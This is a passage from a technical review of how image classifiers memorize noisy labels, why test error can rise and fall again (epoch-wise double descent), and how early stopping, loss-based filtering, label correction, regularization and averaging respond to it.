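Here η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the pull. If ηλ is small, w eventually fluctuates around w* with a variance of about ησ²/(2λ), where σ² is the variance of the disturbances. Features shared by many examples have a large λ, so the network can learn them even at a high learning rate. Features unique to one example have a small λ, so the disturbances keep erasing what the network has learned from them. Cutting η by a factor of ten cuts the variance by the same factor, which may be enough for the network to retain the wrong label.

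The calculation also implies that a very large cut to the learning rate η can delay memorization, because w approaches w* at a speed proportional to it. This may explain why *Unleashing the Potential of Regularization Strategies in Learning with Noisy Labels* recommends an abrupt cut to 1% of the original rate once training loss has stabilized, and finds that this schedule is robust to label noise. The effect of a cut would then depend on its size and on how long training continues afterwards.

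Networks can memorize wrong labels without a cut in the learning rate, as the decline at a constant rate of 0.02 shows. But the learning rate schedule can determine when memorization happens, which makes studies harder to compare. In Maini and colleagues' experiment, the reported start of memorization coincides with the learning rate's peak at epoch 10, after which the rate fell. *How Does Learning Rate Decay Help Modern Neural Networks?* (2019) reports that the schedule also affects what a network learns from clean data. With 10% noisy data, a high initial rate reduced memorization and improved accuracy on complex patterns compared with a low constant rate.

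### A hump in loss without a hump in error

Many studies plot test loss, which can rise even when test error doesn't, if the network gives its wrong answers higher probabilities. With two classes, a wrong answer adds 0.69 to the total loss if the network gives it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the probability is 0.99.

Label noise makes this divergence more likely. Before memorization, the balance point holds the probability of the true class near 0.8 at 20% noise. Memorization then lets the network become almost certain of every answer. Suppose that the network gives its predicted class a probability of 0.8 on every test image and is wrong on 10% of them. Its average test loss is

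0.9 · 0.22 + 0.1 · 1.61 ≈ 0.36

If the probability later rises to 0.999 and the error falls to 8%, the loss becomes

0.92 · 0.001 + 0.08 · 6.91 ≈ 0.55

The loss has risen by half, although the network now classifies more images correctly.

This also happens without added label noise. In *Learning from few examples* (2022), networks learned to predict a person's sex from images of the retina. Validation loss rose during most epochs while accuracy continued to improve, and the researchers attribute the rising loss to confident wrong answers. The ResNet-50 in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* had reached 100% training accuracy by epoch 300, yet over the next 50 epochs its confidence on more of the training examples rose into the highest range.

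A plot of loss can also fail to show a hump in error. If the probability of the true class falls from 0.51 to 0.49 on 5% of the test images, the error rises by five percentage points, but the average loss rises by only 0.002. Slightly higher confidence on the other images would be enough to make the average loss fall.

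## Why test error can fall again

By the time test error reaches the top of the hump, a network has usually memorized most of the wrong labels, and further training does not remove them. In some networks, test error falls again anyway. Adding one term to the neighborhood formula from the nearest-neighbor example shows two ways this could happen:

test error ≈ u + 0.2 · s

As before, 0.2 is the noise rate, and s is the share of each mislabeled example's neighborhood that the network misclassifies because of the wrong label. The new term, u, is the share of test inputs that the network would misclassify even without spillover, because it has not yet learned the patterns that identify them. The formula ignores overlap between these two kinds of error.

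According to the confinement explanation, s shrinks because the network keeps the wrong labels but restricts each one to a smaller region, which reduces spillover. According to the slow-learning explanation, u shrinks because the network is still learning general patterns from the clean examples, and the gains eventually outweigh the damage from the wrong labels.

Suppose u is 0.10 and s rises from 0 to 0.45 during memorization, so test error climbs from 10% to 19%. Test error can then drop to 13% if s falls to 0.15, or if u falls to 0.04 while s stays at 0.45. The test error curve is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires other measurements.

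### The region around a wrong label

The confinement explanation has a familiar parallel in curve fitting. A very high-degree polynomial can follow a smooth curve closely almost everywhere and still pass through a few noisy points by forming a narrow spike at each one. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (Gamba, Englesson and colleagues, 2022) tested whether large image networks fit wrong labels in this way. The researchers trained convolutional networks of many widths for 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise.

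To explore the region around a training image, the researchers made a series of increasingly altered copies. They split each color channel into components and erased a growing number of the smallest ones, which changes the image slightly. They then measured how often the network still predicted the image's training label across the series.

The smallest networks mostly fitted the correctly labeled images. In networks just wide enough to fit the whole training set, small alterations to the training images raised the loss steeply, especially for mislabeled images. The widest networks had lower test error, and they predicted the training label, whether or not it was correct, across the whole range of alterations. The wrong labels therefore covered larger regions in the widest networks, contrary to the confinement explanation.

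Gamba and colleagues suggest that a network barely large enough to fit its training images surrounds them with small, irregular regions, and that this harms its predictions near clean images too. A wider network surrounds all the training images with smooth regions. It does worse near the mislabeled images but better near the clean ones, which are more numerous, so average test error falls.

To check this, they mislabeled 80% of the training images in 20 of CIFAR-100's 100 classes and left the other classes unchanged. As width increased, test error on the unchanged classes fell, rose and fell again. This pattern disappeared on the corrupted classes. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 with only corrupted labels also became smoother beyond a certain width, but their test accuracy stayed close to chance. Smoothness seems to help only where most of the labels are correct.

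These results are evidence against narrow spikes, but a wrong label's effect could still be confined to images very similar to the mislabeled one. The altered copies closely resemble the training image, and Gamba and colleagues caution that they cannot replace new test images. A network could give the wrong label to every near-copy of a mislabeled truck photo and still recognize a similar truck in a different photo. A more direct test would check whether test images close to mislabeled training images are more likely to be misclassified. Gamba and colleagues describe such a test but ran the simpler experiment on CIFAR-100 instead.

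Their comparison of regions is also between networks of different widths, not between epochs. For changes over training time, they used the average sensitivity of the loss L to the input x:

J = average of |∂L/∂x| over the training images

In networks wide enough to fit the training set, J followed a double descent over training time, like test error. But J can fall for a reason unrelated to the size of the regions. With two classes and logistic loss,

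∂L/∂x = (f(x) − y) · ∂h/∂x

so J shrinks as the network becomes more confident of the training labels and the residual f(x) − y approaches zero. The average also combines clean and mislabeled images. A late fall in J is therefore weak evidence about whether spillover has changed.

### Neighbors inside the network

A network classifies an image by its internal activations, so these may be a better place than pixels to look for confinement. In a master's-level research report, *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent*, Gu (2024) looked at the last hidden layer. For each mislabeled training image, Gu found the clean images with the most similar activations and checked whether most of them belonged to the mislabeled image's true class.

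If most of a mislabeled image's neighbors in the network's learned representation belong to its true class, the image is isolated among correctly labeled ones. A similar test image should then land near those correctly labeled images and get the right label. If most of the neighbors belong to the class given by the wrong label, the network has moved the image into that class, and similar test images may end up there too.

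Gu trained networks of different widths with 10% and 20% label noise. In all three families, test error fell again as width increased beyond the hump, but the share of isolated images did not always rise with it:

| Network and dataset | Share isolated around the hump | Share isolated in the widest networks |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | about 70% | nearly 100% |
| Five-layer convolutional, CIFAR-10 | below 60% | about 60% |
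| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | falls to 0% | 0% |

The fully connected networks fit the confinement explanation well. In ResNet18, however, the mislabeled images ended up among clean images of the wrong class, and test error still fell with width, so test error can fall a second time without isolation in the last hidden layer. Gu attributes the difference to ResNet18's greater ability to extract features, which may let it learn the noise along with the real structure. With added label noise, the widest ResNets were about five percentage points less accurate on test images than the widest convolutional networks, so grouping mislabeled images with the wrong class may still reduce test accuracy.

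The separated activations that Kubo and colleagues observed don't settle the matter either, since they also appeared in a network without a second descent.

### A model with slow but useful features

Slow learning can produce a second descent only if the data contain patterns that help on new inputs but take longer to learn than the wrong labels. In *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, Stephenson and Lee (2021) built a linear model with this property. Its inputs vary more in some directions than in others, and gradient descent learns faster along the directions with more variation. They added noise to the training targets only along these fast directions.

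Let a be the part of a pattern that the model has not yet learned. It starts at 1 and decays towards 0. A clean direction contributes a² to the expected test error. A noisy direction with variance λ contributes

a² + (v/λ) · (1 − a)²

where v is the noise level. As the model learns, the first term falls because it captures more of the true pattern, and the second grows because it also fits more of the noise.

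A version with only two directions shows how a hump can arise. Let the fast direction have λ = 1 and let the model learn the slow direction 50 times more slowly. In continuous time, the total error is

e^(−2t) + v · (1 − e^(−t))² + e^(−2t/50)

which starts at 2.00 whatever the noise level. It then develops as follows:

| Noise level v | First minimum | Top of the hump | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
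| 0.1 | no hump | no hump | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1.47 | 1.82 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.65 | 2.79 | 2.00 |

At v = 1, the test error reaches its first minimum when the model has learned about half of the fast pattern. Fitting the rest adds more noise than signal, so the error rises. By the time the error peaks, the model has almost finished learning the fast pattern, and any further change comes from the slow pattern, which has no noise. The error caused by fitting noise remains, but learning the slow pattern removes more error than the noise added, so the test error falls below its first minimum.

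When noise is low, below about v = 0.3 in this example, the gains from the slow pattern always exceed the damage, so no hump forms. Above about v = 1.6, test error still falls a second time, but not enough to make up for the damage, so the first minimum is the better place to stop.

Stephenson and Lee's full model has a range of variances instead of two. It includes these cases and one more, in which the error rises and does not fall again. The model shows double descent only when the number of input features is close to the number of examples.

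The weak point of this explanation is its assumption that the slow directions are free of noise. Stephenson and Lee made this assumption because the second descent requires it, and they note that earlier linear models with evenly spread noise did not produce epoch-wise double descent. In Li and colleagues' account of why networks learn correct labels first, isolated wrong labels lie mostly along the slow-changing patterns, which seems to be the opposite arrangement.

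The two accounts are compatible if a network learns the common patterns first, then memorizes wrong labels, and learns some subtler patterns only after that. A linear model can show that this order would make test error rise and then fall again, but not that photographs contain subtler patterns that are learned this late.

Stephenson and Lee tested for such patterns by removing them. They split the CIFAR-10 training images into principal components, which are directions in the space of pixels ordered by how much the images vary along them. They kept only the largest components, corrupted some of the labels and trained ResNet18 on these images. (The paper's text gives a noise rate of 10%, but the figure caption gives 20%.) The hump weakened as they removed more components and vanished when they kept 100 of the 3,072, which still accounted for 90% of the variance. The network could still fit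 the altered training set, including its wrong labels, but test error was higher.

This fits the slow-learning explanation, because the removed components carried useful information. But the experiment is not a clean test, because the test images kept all their components, so the network had to classify images with fine detail it had never seen in training. Stephenson and Lee also acknowledge that a deep network may not be slow to learn the patterns that a linear model learns slowly.

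### Test images lost and gained

The two explanations imply different results for individual test images. Suppose the network misclassifies a photo because a mislabeled training image is nearby. If the wrong label's region later shrinks, the network should classify that photo correctly again. With slow learning, the network would instead begin to classify correctly photos it had not recognized before.

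Stern, Corn and Weinshall (2025), in *Forget Me Not*, kept track of this. They compared the network at epoch e with the network at the end of training and defined two quantities:

- L(e) is the share of test images that the network misclassifies at epoch e and classifies correctly at the end.
- F(e), the forget fraction, is the share that it classifies correctly at epoch e and misclassifies at the end.

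The network's correct answers at the end consist of those it already had at epoch e, minus the ones it lost, plus the ones it gained. Therefore

final accuracy = accuracy at epoch e + L(e) − F(e)

Suppose test accuracy is 82% at the first minimum of test error, 74% at the top of the hump and 80% at the end. Under pure confinement, the network might lose eight points and then regain six of them. Measured from the first minimum, L is 0 and F is 2 points, so final accuracy is 82 + 0 − 2 = 80%. Under pure slow learning, all eight points could stay lost while the network gains six points on images it had never classified correctly. L is then 6 points and F is 8, so final accuracy is 82 + 6 − 8 = 80%. The forget fraction is four times as large under slow learning, even though the accuracy curves are identical.

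Stern and colleagues' label-noise experiments look much more like the second case. The network did not recover a large share of the test images it lost during the hump. Most of the images it gained during the second descent were ones it had previously misclassified.

They also examined the training images that still had a high loss during the second descent. Clean images outnumbered mislabeled ones for most of this period, so the network was by then mainly fitting correct labels. They conclude that epoch-wise double descent happens because the network learns difficult general patterns in the clean data and irrelevant features of the mislabeled data at the same time.

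This is the best available evidence for choosing between the explanations, and it favors slow learning. If shrinking regions were the main cause of the second descent, most of the gains should have been recoveries, meaning test images that the network had classified correctly, then got wrong, then got right again. Some confinement may still occur, since a minority of the gains could have been recoveries.

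The count of high-loss images is weaker evidence than what happens to the test images. At a noise rate of 20%, clean images outnumber mislabeled ones four to one, so they would form the majority of the high-loss images even if both groups were equally likely to have a high loss. A clean majority therefore doesn't show that clean images were harder to fit than mislabeled ones, though it does suggest that they still had a large influence on the updates.

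It also does not show that the network was learning general patterns from them. Some of the late gains could come from memorizing the rare but correctly labeled images that Feldman describes. In the formula at the start of this section, either process lowers u and leaves s unchanged.

### Forgetting without a hump

Stern and colleagues found a weaker version of the same process in networks trained without added label noise. They trained several convolutional networks and vision transformers on CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet. Test accuracy kept improving, yet each network ended up misclassifying some test images it had earlier classified correctly. They call this local overfitting, because performance declines only in parts of the input space.

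Many of the test images that the networks got wrong at the end of training had been classified correctly for much of it. Some of this forgetting could be chance, since predictions for borderline images switch back and forth during training, but random switching would not easily produce so many errors on images that had been classified correctly for so long. Three sizes of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, reached similar final accuracy on ImageNet, but the larger networks forgot more.

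If the forgotten answers were useful, an earlier version of the network should be able to correct some of the final version's mistakes. Stern and colleagues took the version from the epoch with the highest forget fraction and averaged its predicted probabilities with those of the final network, using validation data to choose how much weight each received. They then added more versions in the same way. The combination was more accurate than the final network alone, with and without label noise.

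The identity also explains why memorization doesn't always produce a hump. Test accuracy falls only while a network loses correct answers faster than it gains them. Even if a network memorizes every wrong label and starts misclassifying some test images as a result, its test error won't rise if it learns from the clean examples to classify at least as many others correctly at the same time. This may have happened in Kubo and colleagues' network with four hidden layers, which fitted the wrong labels without a rise in test loss, but they did not track individual test images.

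### What changes inside the network during the recovery

In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) divided networks into an encoder, which turns an input into the activations of the last hidden layer, and a readout, the final linear layer that turns those activations into a prediction. They measured the two separately while a network trained on noisy labels went through epoch-wise double descent.

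One measure was the accuracy of a linear probe, a new linear classifier fitted to the encoder's activations. If the probe is more accurate than the network, the encoder contains information that the readout is not using well. Another measure was the critical dimension, found by projecting the activations at random onto fewer and fewer dimensions until a linear boundary can separate the classes only half of the time. A higher critical dimension means the classes are more entangled.

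While test accuracy was falling, the critical dimension rose, so the classes became harder to separate. The probe's accuracy on clean labels leveled off, but it was higher than the network's own accuracy on both training and test images. So during the hump, the encoder's representations got worse, and the readout also made poor use of the information that remained. When Chou and colleagues removed the label noise, both the double descent and these problems disappeared.

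The important measure for the recovery is alignment, which compares how similar the network's activations are for each pair of images with whether the two images share a label. When alignment with a set of labels is high, the readout can learn those labels quickly from the current activations. During the second descent, alignment with the training set's noisy labels rose above alignment with clean labels on either training or test images. Chou and colleagues take this to mean that noisy labels had come to dominate the readout's updates.

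That result and the finding that clean images made up most of the high-loss images during the second descent can both hold. One study measured alignment, which depends on how the encoder has arranged the images, while the other measured which images still had a high loss. Once an encoder has placed a truck image mislabeled as an automobile among the automobiles, the encoder's activations match the noisy labels closely, even if the network has almost stopped learning from that image and is now mainly fitting clean ones. Gu found this arrangement in wide ResNet18 networks.

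The alignment result is therefore compatible with the slow-learning explanation but does not support it. A rise in the probe's accuracy on new images during the recovery would support it, since that would suggest that the encoder was learning useful features. The representations worsened during the hump, but memorization would be expected to cause that under either explanation.

Confinement is consistent with the recovery in one respect. When an encoder sorts training images by their noisy labels, it in a sense separates the mislabeled images from others of their true class, so the readout no longer has to bend its boundaries around them. But this would reduce test error only if the encoder did not move similar test images along with them, and the alignment scores do not show whether it did. Neither the worsening representations nor the dominance of noisy labels explains by itself why test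 accuracy recovers.

### Replacing the final layer

In another experiment, Stephenson and Lee tested what would happen if the final layer could skip to the end of its training. They trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 in the usual way, with noise rates from 0% to 40%. At different epochs, they replaced only the final layer's weights, using a formula that approximates the weights it would reach after unlimited training on the current activations.

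The hump disappeared at every noise rate. With label noise, the networks with the new final layer also had lower test error than the originals, and without noise the two did about equally well. This agrees with Umar and colleagues' evidence that much of the harm arises between the last hidden layer and the output, and with the gap that Chou and colleagues found between the probe and the network.

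Stephenson and Lee attribute the result to slow learning. If the hump exists because the final layer learns its useful features at different times, skipping to the end of that learning should remove it. But the new layer may also have helped by reducing spillover. The last hidden layer of a standard ResNet18 has 512 units, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. A linear layer fitted to all of them at once has far too few weights to memorize thousands of wrong labels individually, unless the encoder has already arranged the images to match those labels. Otherwise, it has to average over many images, much like the vote among neighbors.

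Nakkiran and colleagues hypothesized that test error can rise when a training procedure is just able to fit all its examples. Stephenson and Lee present their modified procedure as a counterexample, because it passes through that point without a hump in test error. They propose that double descent comes from the interaction between noise and features that networks learn at different speeds. They also describe work by Heckel and Yilmaz, who found that linear regression can produce epoch-wise double descent when its features have different scales, and that giving each feature a suitable learning rate removed the hump.

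### Which minimum is lower

The second descent goes below the first minimum when the network gains more after that minimum than it permanently loses. In the accuracy identity, with e set at the first minimum, this means that L(e) exceeds F(e). More label noise should increase the losses, while the network can gain only a limited amount from the clean examples. Test error should therefore be lower at the end of training when the noise rate is low, and lower at the first minimum when it is high.

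Stephenson and Lee found this pattern in ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. They trained networks of several widths at noise rates from 0% to 10%, with ten random seeds for each combination. A width of 64 is standard for this architecture.

| Noise rate | Hump at width 64 | Lower test error at width 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | end of training |
| 2.5% | barely visible | end of training |
| 5% | yes | end of training |
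| 10% | yes | first minimum |

At a width of 92, test error was still lower at the end of training than at the first minimum with 7.5% noise, but the first minimum was again lower with 10%. Networks with widths of 4 and 32 had little or no hump at any noise rate. At 2.5% noise, the hump was about as large as the ordinary fluctuations in test error during training, so the exact threshold is uncertain. A smaller hump at lower noise rates could have gone unnoticed.

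Stephenson and Lee argue that the earlier hypothesis of Nakkiran and colleagues implies a hump at every noise rate, whereas in their own model a hump requires a minimum amount of noise. No hump is visible below 2.5% noise, which fits their model, but there could be one too small to see.

The noise rate alone does not determine whether test error is lower at its first minimum or at the end of training. With 10% noise, Nakkiran and colleagues reported a run in which it was lower at the end, whereas Stephenson and Lee found it was lower at the first minimum. Both studies used ResNet18-type networks, but differences in the optimizer, learning rate or length of training could explain the different results.

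The second descent can be very slow, so test error may still be falling when researchers stop training. In the experiments with a replaced final layer, Stephenson and Lee attribute the higher error of the ordinary networks to this slow convergence. Test error after a few hundred epochs could therefore be higher than at the first minimum, even if much longer training of the same network would bring it below that minimum.

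### When the learning rate keeps a network from the second descent

Some networks may never reach the second descent, however long they train. Kodryan, Lobacheva and colleagues (2022), in *Training Scale-Invariant Neural Networks on the Sphere Can Happen in Three Regimes*, studied networks with batch normalization, a step that rescales activations within the network. Multiplying all the weights before such a step by the same positive number leaves the output unchanged, so only the direction of the weight vector θ matters. The same learning rate η turns a long vector less than a short one. The effective learning rate takes this into account:

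effective learning rate = η / |θ|²

Doubling the length of the weight vector therefore cuts the effective rate to a quarter.

A small example shows why a constant rate can leave training stuck. The function α · x²/(x² + y²) does not change when x and y are both multiplied by the same number, and its lowest value is 0. Kodryan and colleagues proved that gradient descent reaches this minimum if the effective rate is below 1/α. At a higher rate r, it settles at

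½ · (α − 1/r)

With α = 1, a rate of 0.5 leads to the minimum, but a rate of 2 leaves the function at 0.25 indefinitely.

They found similar behavior in a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18, which they trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 1,000 epochs while holding the length of the weight vector constant. Training loss fell close to zero at low effective learning rates and leveled off well above zero at medium rates. At the highest rates, the networks did no better than guessing.

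A zone of high sharpness, where small changes to the weights alter the loss a lot, lay between the low and the medium rates. Only networks with a low enough effective rate got through it. The peak in sharpness correlated with the peak in test error during epoch-wise double descent, and label noise made the sharpness peak much more noticeable.

A network whose effective rate is slightly too high may therefore stall near the top of the hump, after most of the harm from memorization but before test error falls again. At a much higher rate, training levels off at a higher loss, possibly before the network has memorized many wrong labels. That would fit the earlier finding that a high constant learning rate can almost entirely prevent memorization. However, the link to test error is a correlation, so it does not show that the sharp zone causes the hump.

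In ordinary training on CIFAR-10, with momentum and data augmentation, ResNet-18 passed through the sharp zone at constant learning rates below 0.01 but stayed in it at rates of 0.01 or more. It could also pass through when the rate was gradually lowered to zero over 200 epochs. This schedule worked best with starting rates between 0.02 and 0.5, because higher starting rates left too little time at low rates for the loss to fall.

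## Stopping, filtering, relabeling and averaging

Early in training, a network often classifies its mislabeled examples correctly, but it stops doing so as it memorizes their wrong labels. Early stopping keeps a version of the network from before this happens. Filtering and relabeling use the network's behavior during training to find doubtful labels and remove or change them. Averaging lets training continue and combines networks from several epochs or runs. Each method depends on wrong labels affecting training differently from correct ones.

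### Choosing an epoch with noisy validation labels

Early stopping uses a validation set of labeled examples that the network does not train on. After each epoch, the researcher measures the error on this set and saves the network's parameters. Training ends once the error has not improved for a chosen number of epochs (the patience), and the saved parameters from the best epoch become the final network. If the patience is shorter than the hump, training ends before the second descent, even if the error would then have fallen below its first minimum.

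The validation labels often come from the same annotators as the training labels, so some of them are wrong too. With C classes and uniform noise at a rate of δ, the prediction of a network with a true error of e can disagree with the validation label in two ways:

- The prediction is correct and the label is wrong, which has probability (1 − e) · δ.
- The prediction is wrong and the label is not that same wrong class, which has probability e · (1 − δ/(C − 1)).

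Adding these gives the straight-line relation introduced earlier:

measured error = δ + e · (1 − δC/(C − 1))

As long as the line slopes upward, the best epoch on noisy labels is also the best epoch on correct ones, apart from sampling variation.

Wrong labels in the validation set shrink the differences in measured error between epochs. With two classes and a fraction δ = 0.25 of labels wrong, the measured error is 0.25 + 0.5e, where e is the true error, so a rise in true error from 20% to 25% appears as a rise from 35% to 37.5%. Random variation does not shrink, because with two classes each changed prediction still moves the error count by one, and a wrong label only reverses the direction. Detecting the same rise with the same confidence therefore takes about four times as many validation examples.

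The derivation assumes that the wrong labels are unrelated to the network's mistakes. Under pair noise at a rate of 40%, a correct prediction disagrees with the label 40% of the time, a prediction of the paired class disagrees 60% of the time, and any other prediction always disagrees. Suppose that between two epochs the network corrects mistakes of this last kind on 1% of the images but starts to predict the paired class for another 2%, which it had classified correctly. The true error rises by one percentage point, while the measured error falls by 0.2 points.

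Mistakes that annotators repeat on similar inputs can hide a much larger rise in true error. In the earlier example, a tenth of the inputs formed a subgroup in which 60% of the labels had the same error. If the validation labels have the same errors at the same rate, a network that classifies every input correctly has a measured error of 6%. Once the network has learned the wrong label for the whole subgroup, its true error is 10% but its measured error is 4%, so early stopping would choose the worse network. More validation examples from the same annotators would not help, but a small set with carefully checked labels could.

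Even when the validation labels are correct, an epoch may have the best validation score partly by chance. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025) tracked a large language model's scores on various tasks during training and found that the scores often fluctuated, both overall and on individual examples.

### Keeping the examples with the lowest loss

Small-loss selection is meant to remove wrong labels before the network memorizes them. A simple version trains on all the data for a few epochs. It then ranks the examples in each batch by loss and updates the network only on those with the lowest loss. If the noise rate is 20%, it keeps 80 examples from a batch of 100.

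This can work because clean and mislabeled examples have different losses at the balance point described earlier. With two classes and 20% noise, a clean example has a loss of 0.22 at that point and a mislabeled one has a loss of 1.61. Both losses are close to zero after the network has memorized the labels, so selection has to begin before then.

The number of examples to keep depends on the noise rate, which is usually unknown. If the real rate is 20%, someone who assumes 10% will keep at least ten wrong labels in a typical batch of 100, even if the ranking is perfect, and someone who assumes 30% will discard at least ten correct ones.

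Selection can also reinforce its own mistakes. If the method selects a mislabeled example, training on it lowers its loss, which makes the method more likely to select it again. Co-teaching tries to prevent this by training two networks, each on the examples with low loss under the other. Liu, Razavian and colleagues list results for a later version, Co-teaching+, on CIFAR-10. At 20% uniform noise, its highest accuracy during training was 89.5%, compared with 86.8% for ordinary training. At 80% noise, the figures were 67.4% and 62.9%.

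A filter that selects low-loss examples keeps the ones the network already predicts well, which slows learning. If the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.95, the residual is only 0.05, so the example contributes little to an update. The filter also discards hard clean examples and keeps any systematic errors that the network learned early.

The loss at a single epoch is unreliable, so some methods use losses from the whole training run. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) describes several ways to turn an example's losses at different epochs into one score. One is to average them. Over 100 epochs, a mislabeled example might have a loss of 3 for the first 50 and 0.01 after that, while a clean example has a loss of 3 for only the first five and 0.01 after that. Their final losses are identical, but their averages are about 1.5 and 0.16. Another score counts the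 epochs until the network has predicted the given label several times in a row. Yuan and colleagues used this measure to rank images by learning order. A third method, CTRL, divides training into windows, groups the examples of each labeled class by their losses in each window, and counts how often an example falls into a high-loss group.

### ChronoSelect's compressed history

Storing a prediction for every example at every epoch takes a lot of memory. *ChronoSelect* instead stores four running averages. It makes two altered versions of each image, one changed slightly and one changed strongly, and keeps four averages of the predicted probabilities for each version. The newest average, m4, takes in the current prediction p at epoch t:

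m4(t) = (t − 3)/(t + 1) · m4(t − 1) + 4/(t + 1) · p(t)

The next one, m3, takes in the previous value of m4:

m3(t) = (t − 2)/(t + 1) · m3(t − 1) + 3/(t + 1) · m4(t − 1)

The averages m2 and m1 follow the same pattern, with new information weighted by 2/(t + 1) and 1/(t + 1), respectively. At epoch 99, the current prediction makes up 4% of m4 and is not yet included in the others, so m1 mostly reflects much earlier training.

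At each epoch, the method computes the loss of the given label under all four averages and sorts the examples into three sets:

- **Clean:** the loss falls at every step from m1 to m4 for both versions of the image, and the two versions have the same top class under every average.
- **Boundary:** the loss falls in the same way, but the top classes differ at least once.
- **Noisy:** the loss does not fall at every step.

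The network trains on the clean set with ordinary cross-entropy. For the boundary set, the loss is (1 − p^0.7)/0.7, where p is the probability of the given label. Unlike cross-entropy, this loss has an upper limit, about 1.43, so a doubtful label has less influence. For the noisy set, the method ignores the labels and trains two networks to give matching predictions for differently altered copies of the same image.

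A falling loss is evidence that a label is correct only before memorization begins, since the loss on a wrong label also falls as the network memorizes it. The method therefore has to identify wrong labels early and exclude them from supervised training afterwards. A systematic mistake that the network learns early would meet the criteria for the clean set. The paper's two theorems do not address this problem, because they concern whether the stored averages settle when the network's predictions settle, and wrong predictions can also settle.

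*ChronoSelect* reports these test accuracies for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with instance-dependent noise:

| Examples used in training | 20% noise | 40% noise |
|---|---|---|
| All, treated as clean | 83.53% | 68.03% |
| Clean set only | 94.11% | 92.45% |
| Clean and noisy sets | 94.73% | 93.29% |
| All three sets | 96.78% | 96.09% |

Most of the improvement came from training on the clean set alone. The comparison omits an ordinary small-loss filter in the same training setup, so it does not show how much the stored history contributed. The advantage over DISC, an earlier method with thresholds that change during training, was at most 0.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 with 60% noise, DISC was more accurate, at 69.57% compared with 69.37%.

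### Changing labels and counteracting their effect

Filtering loses the information in the images it removes. Label correction keeps those images and replaces their labels with the network's predictions, or with a mixture of the two:

new label = w · given label + (1 − w) · predicted probabilities

Suppose the network gives an image a 0.8 probability of being a truck and 0.2 of being an automobile, but the label is "automobile". With w = 0.5, the new label is 0.4 truck and 0.6 automobile, so the wrong label has less effect. This works if the network tends to be right where the label is wrong. If annotators labeled most blurred trucks as automobiles, the network would learn their mistake, and averaging would weaken the remaining correct labels. Researchers have also tried refining labels this way in reinforcement learning on noisy answers.

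Early-learning regularization, the method that Liu, Razavian and colleagues based on their proof for linear classifiers, leaves the labels unchanged and adds a term to the loss:

loss = cross-entropy + (λ/n) · Σ log(1 − p(i) · t(i))

Here n is the number of examples, p(i) is the vector of predicted probabilities for example i, and λ sets the strength of the term. The target t(i) is a running average of the network's past predictions for that example:

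t(i) ← β · t(i) + (1 − β) · p(i)

The constant β lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value gives older predictions more weight. The product p(i) · t(i) is large when the current prediction agrees with the target. Lowering the added term therefore keeps the network's predictions close to its earlier ones, which were more likely to be right about the mislabeled examples.

The effect is clearest at the balance point, where the true class has a probability of 0.8 with two classes and 20% noise. Suppose that its target is 0.9. Under cross-entropy, the residuals of −0.2 for clean examples and +0.8 for mislabeled ones cancel on average. A negative residual raises the probability of the true class. The added term contributes

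0.8/(1 − 0.74) · (0.1 − 0.9) · 0.2 ≈ −0.49

to both residuals when λ = 1, where 0.74 is the product of prediction and target. The residuals become −0.69 and +0.31. Clean examples now have a much greater influence, mislabeled ones have less, and the average update favors the true class again.

Liu and colleagues tried the more obvious approach of penalizing the distance between predictions and targets, but it led the network to overfit the targets. In their own method, if the network starts to memorize a wrong label despite the added term, the target will gradually shift towards that label as well, because older predictions lose their weight. With β = 0.9, predictions more than 20 updates old have a combined weight of only about 12%.

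With a ResNet-34, they report the following test accuracies:

| Label noise | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | CIFAR-10, regularized | CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | CIFAR-100, regularized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% uniform | 86.98% | 91.16% | 58.72% | 74.21% |
| 40% uniform | 81.88% | 89.15% | 48.20% | 68.28% |
| 80% uniform | 53.82% | 73.86% | 18.10% | 29.78% |
| 40% class-dependent | 80.11% | 90.12% | 42.74% | 73.26% |

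The cross-entropy figures come from an earlier paper that used the same architecture. On Clothing1M, a set of a million shopping images with an estimated 38.5% of labels wrong, the method raised accuracy from 69.10% to 72.87%. That is a smaller gain than most of the gains with simulated noise, although the network was also pretrained.

An extended version added a second network, blending of training images, and averaging of the network's weights over training. It reached 74.81% accuracy on Clothing1M, about the same as DivideMix (74.76%), which filters examples by loss and treats the rejected ones as unlabeled. Without the other additions, weight averaging raised a single network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 80% noise from 72.54% to 76.50%.

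*Planning to Learn* (2026) proposes a loss that ignores examples once they are too far from being learned. The paper calls it a horizon loss because the range of examples still used shrinks during training. On MNIST with 30% noise and cross-entropy training, the average probability that the network assigned to the wrong labels of mislabeled examples first fell, then rose for the rest of training. With the horizon loss, this probability followed the same course for the first half of training but then fell, ending at about a third of the cross-entropy value. In the paper's simplified model, ignoring an example cannot worsen the network's fit to that example's label. The paper therefore attributes the decline to parameters that the mislabeled examples share with others.

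### Averaging past the first minimum

Early stopping gives up whatever the network would have learned later from clean examples. Averaging may keep more of it. Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Post-Hoc Reversal*, studied three operations that researchers can apply to networks after training:

- **Weight averaging** combines all the saved networks from one run by averaging their parameters. For epoch t, the average is (θ(1) + … + θ(t))/t.
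- **An ensemble** averages the outputs of networks from separate runs.
- **Temperature scaling** divides a network's outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities. A constant above 1 makes the network less confident without changing its top prediction.

Practitioners usually find the best epoch for a single network and then apply these operations. Ranjan and colleagues found that this often selects too early an epoch. A later epoch can be worse for each network alone but better after averaging, a pattern they call post-hoc reversal.

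The main experiments trained a pretrained ResNet18 on 40,000 images with human labels from CIFAR-10-N. Each experiment ran for 100 epochs with a gradually falling learning rate and was repeated eight times. One label set had about 17% noise, and the "worst" set had about 40%. As the noise increased, a hump appeared in the test error of single networks, and the second descent compared less favorably with the first minimum.

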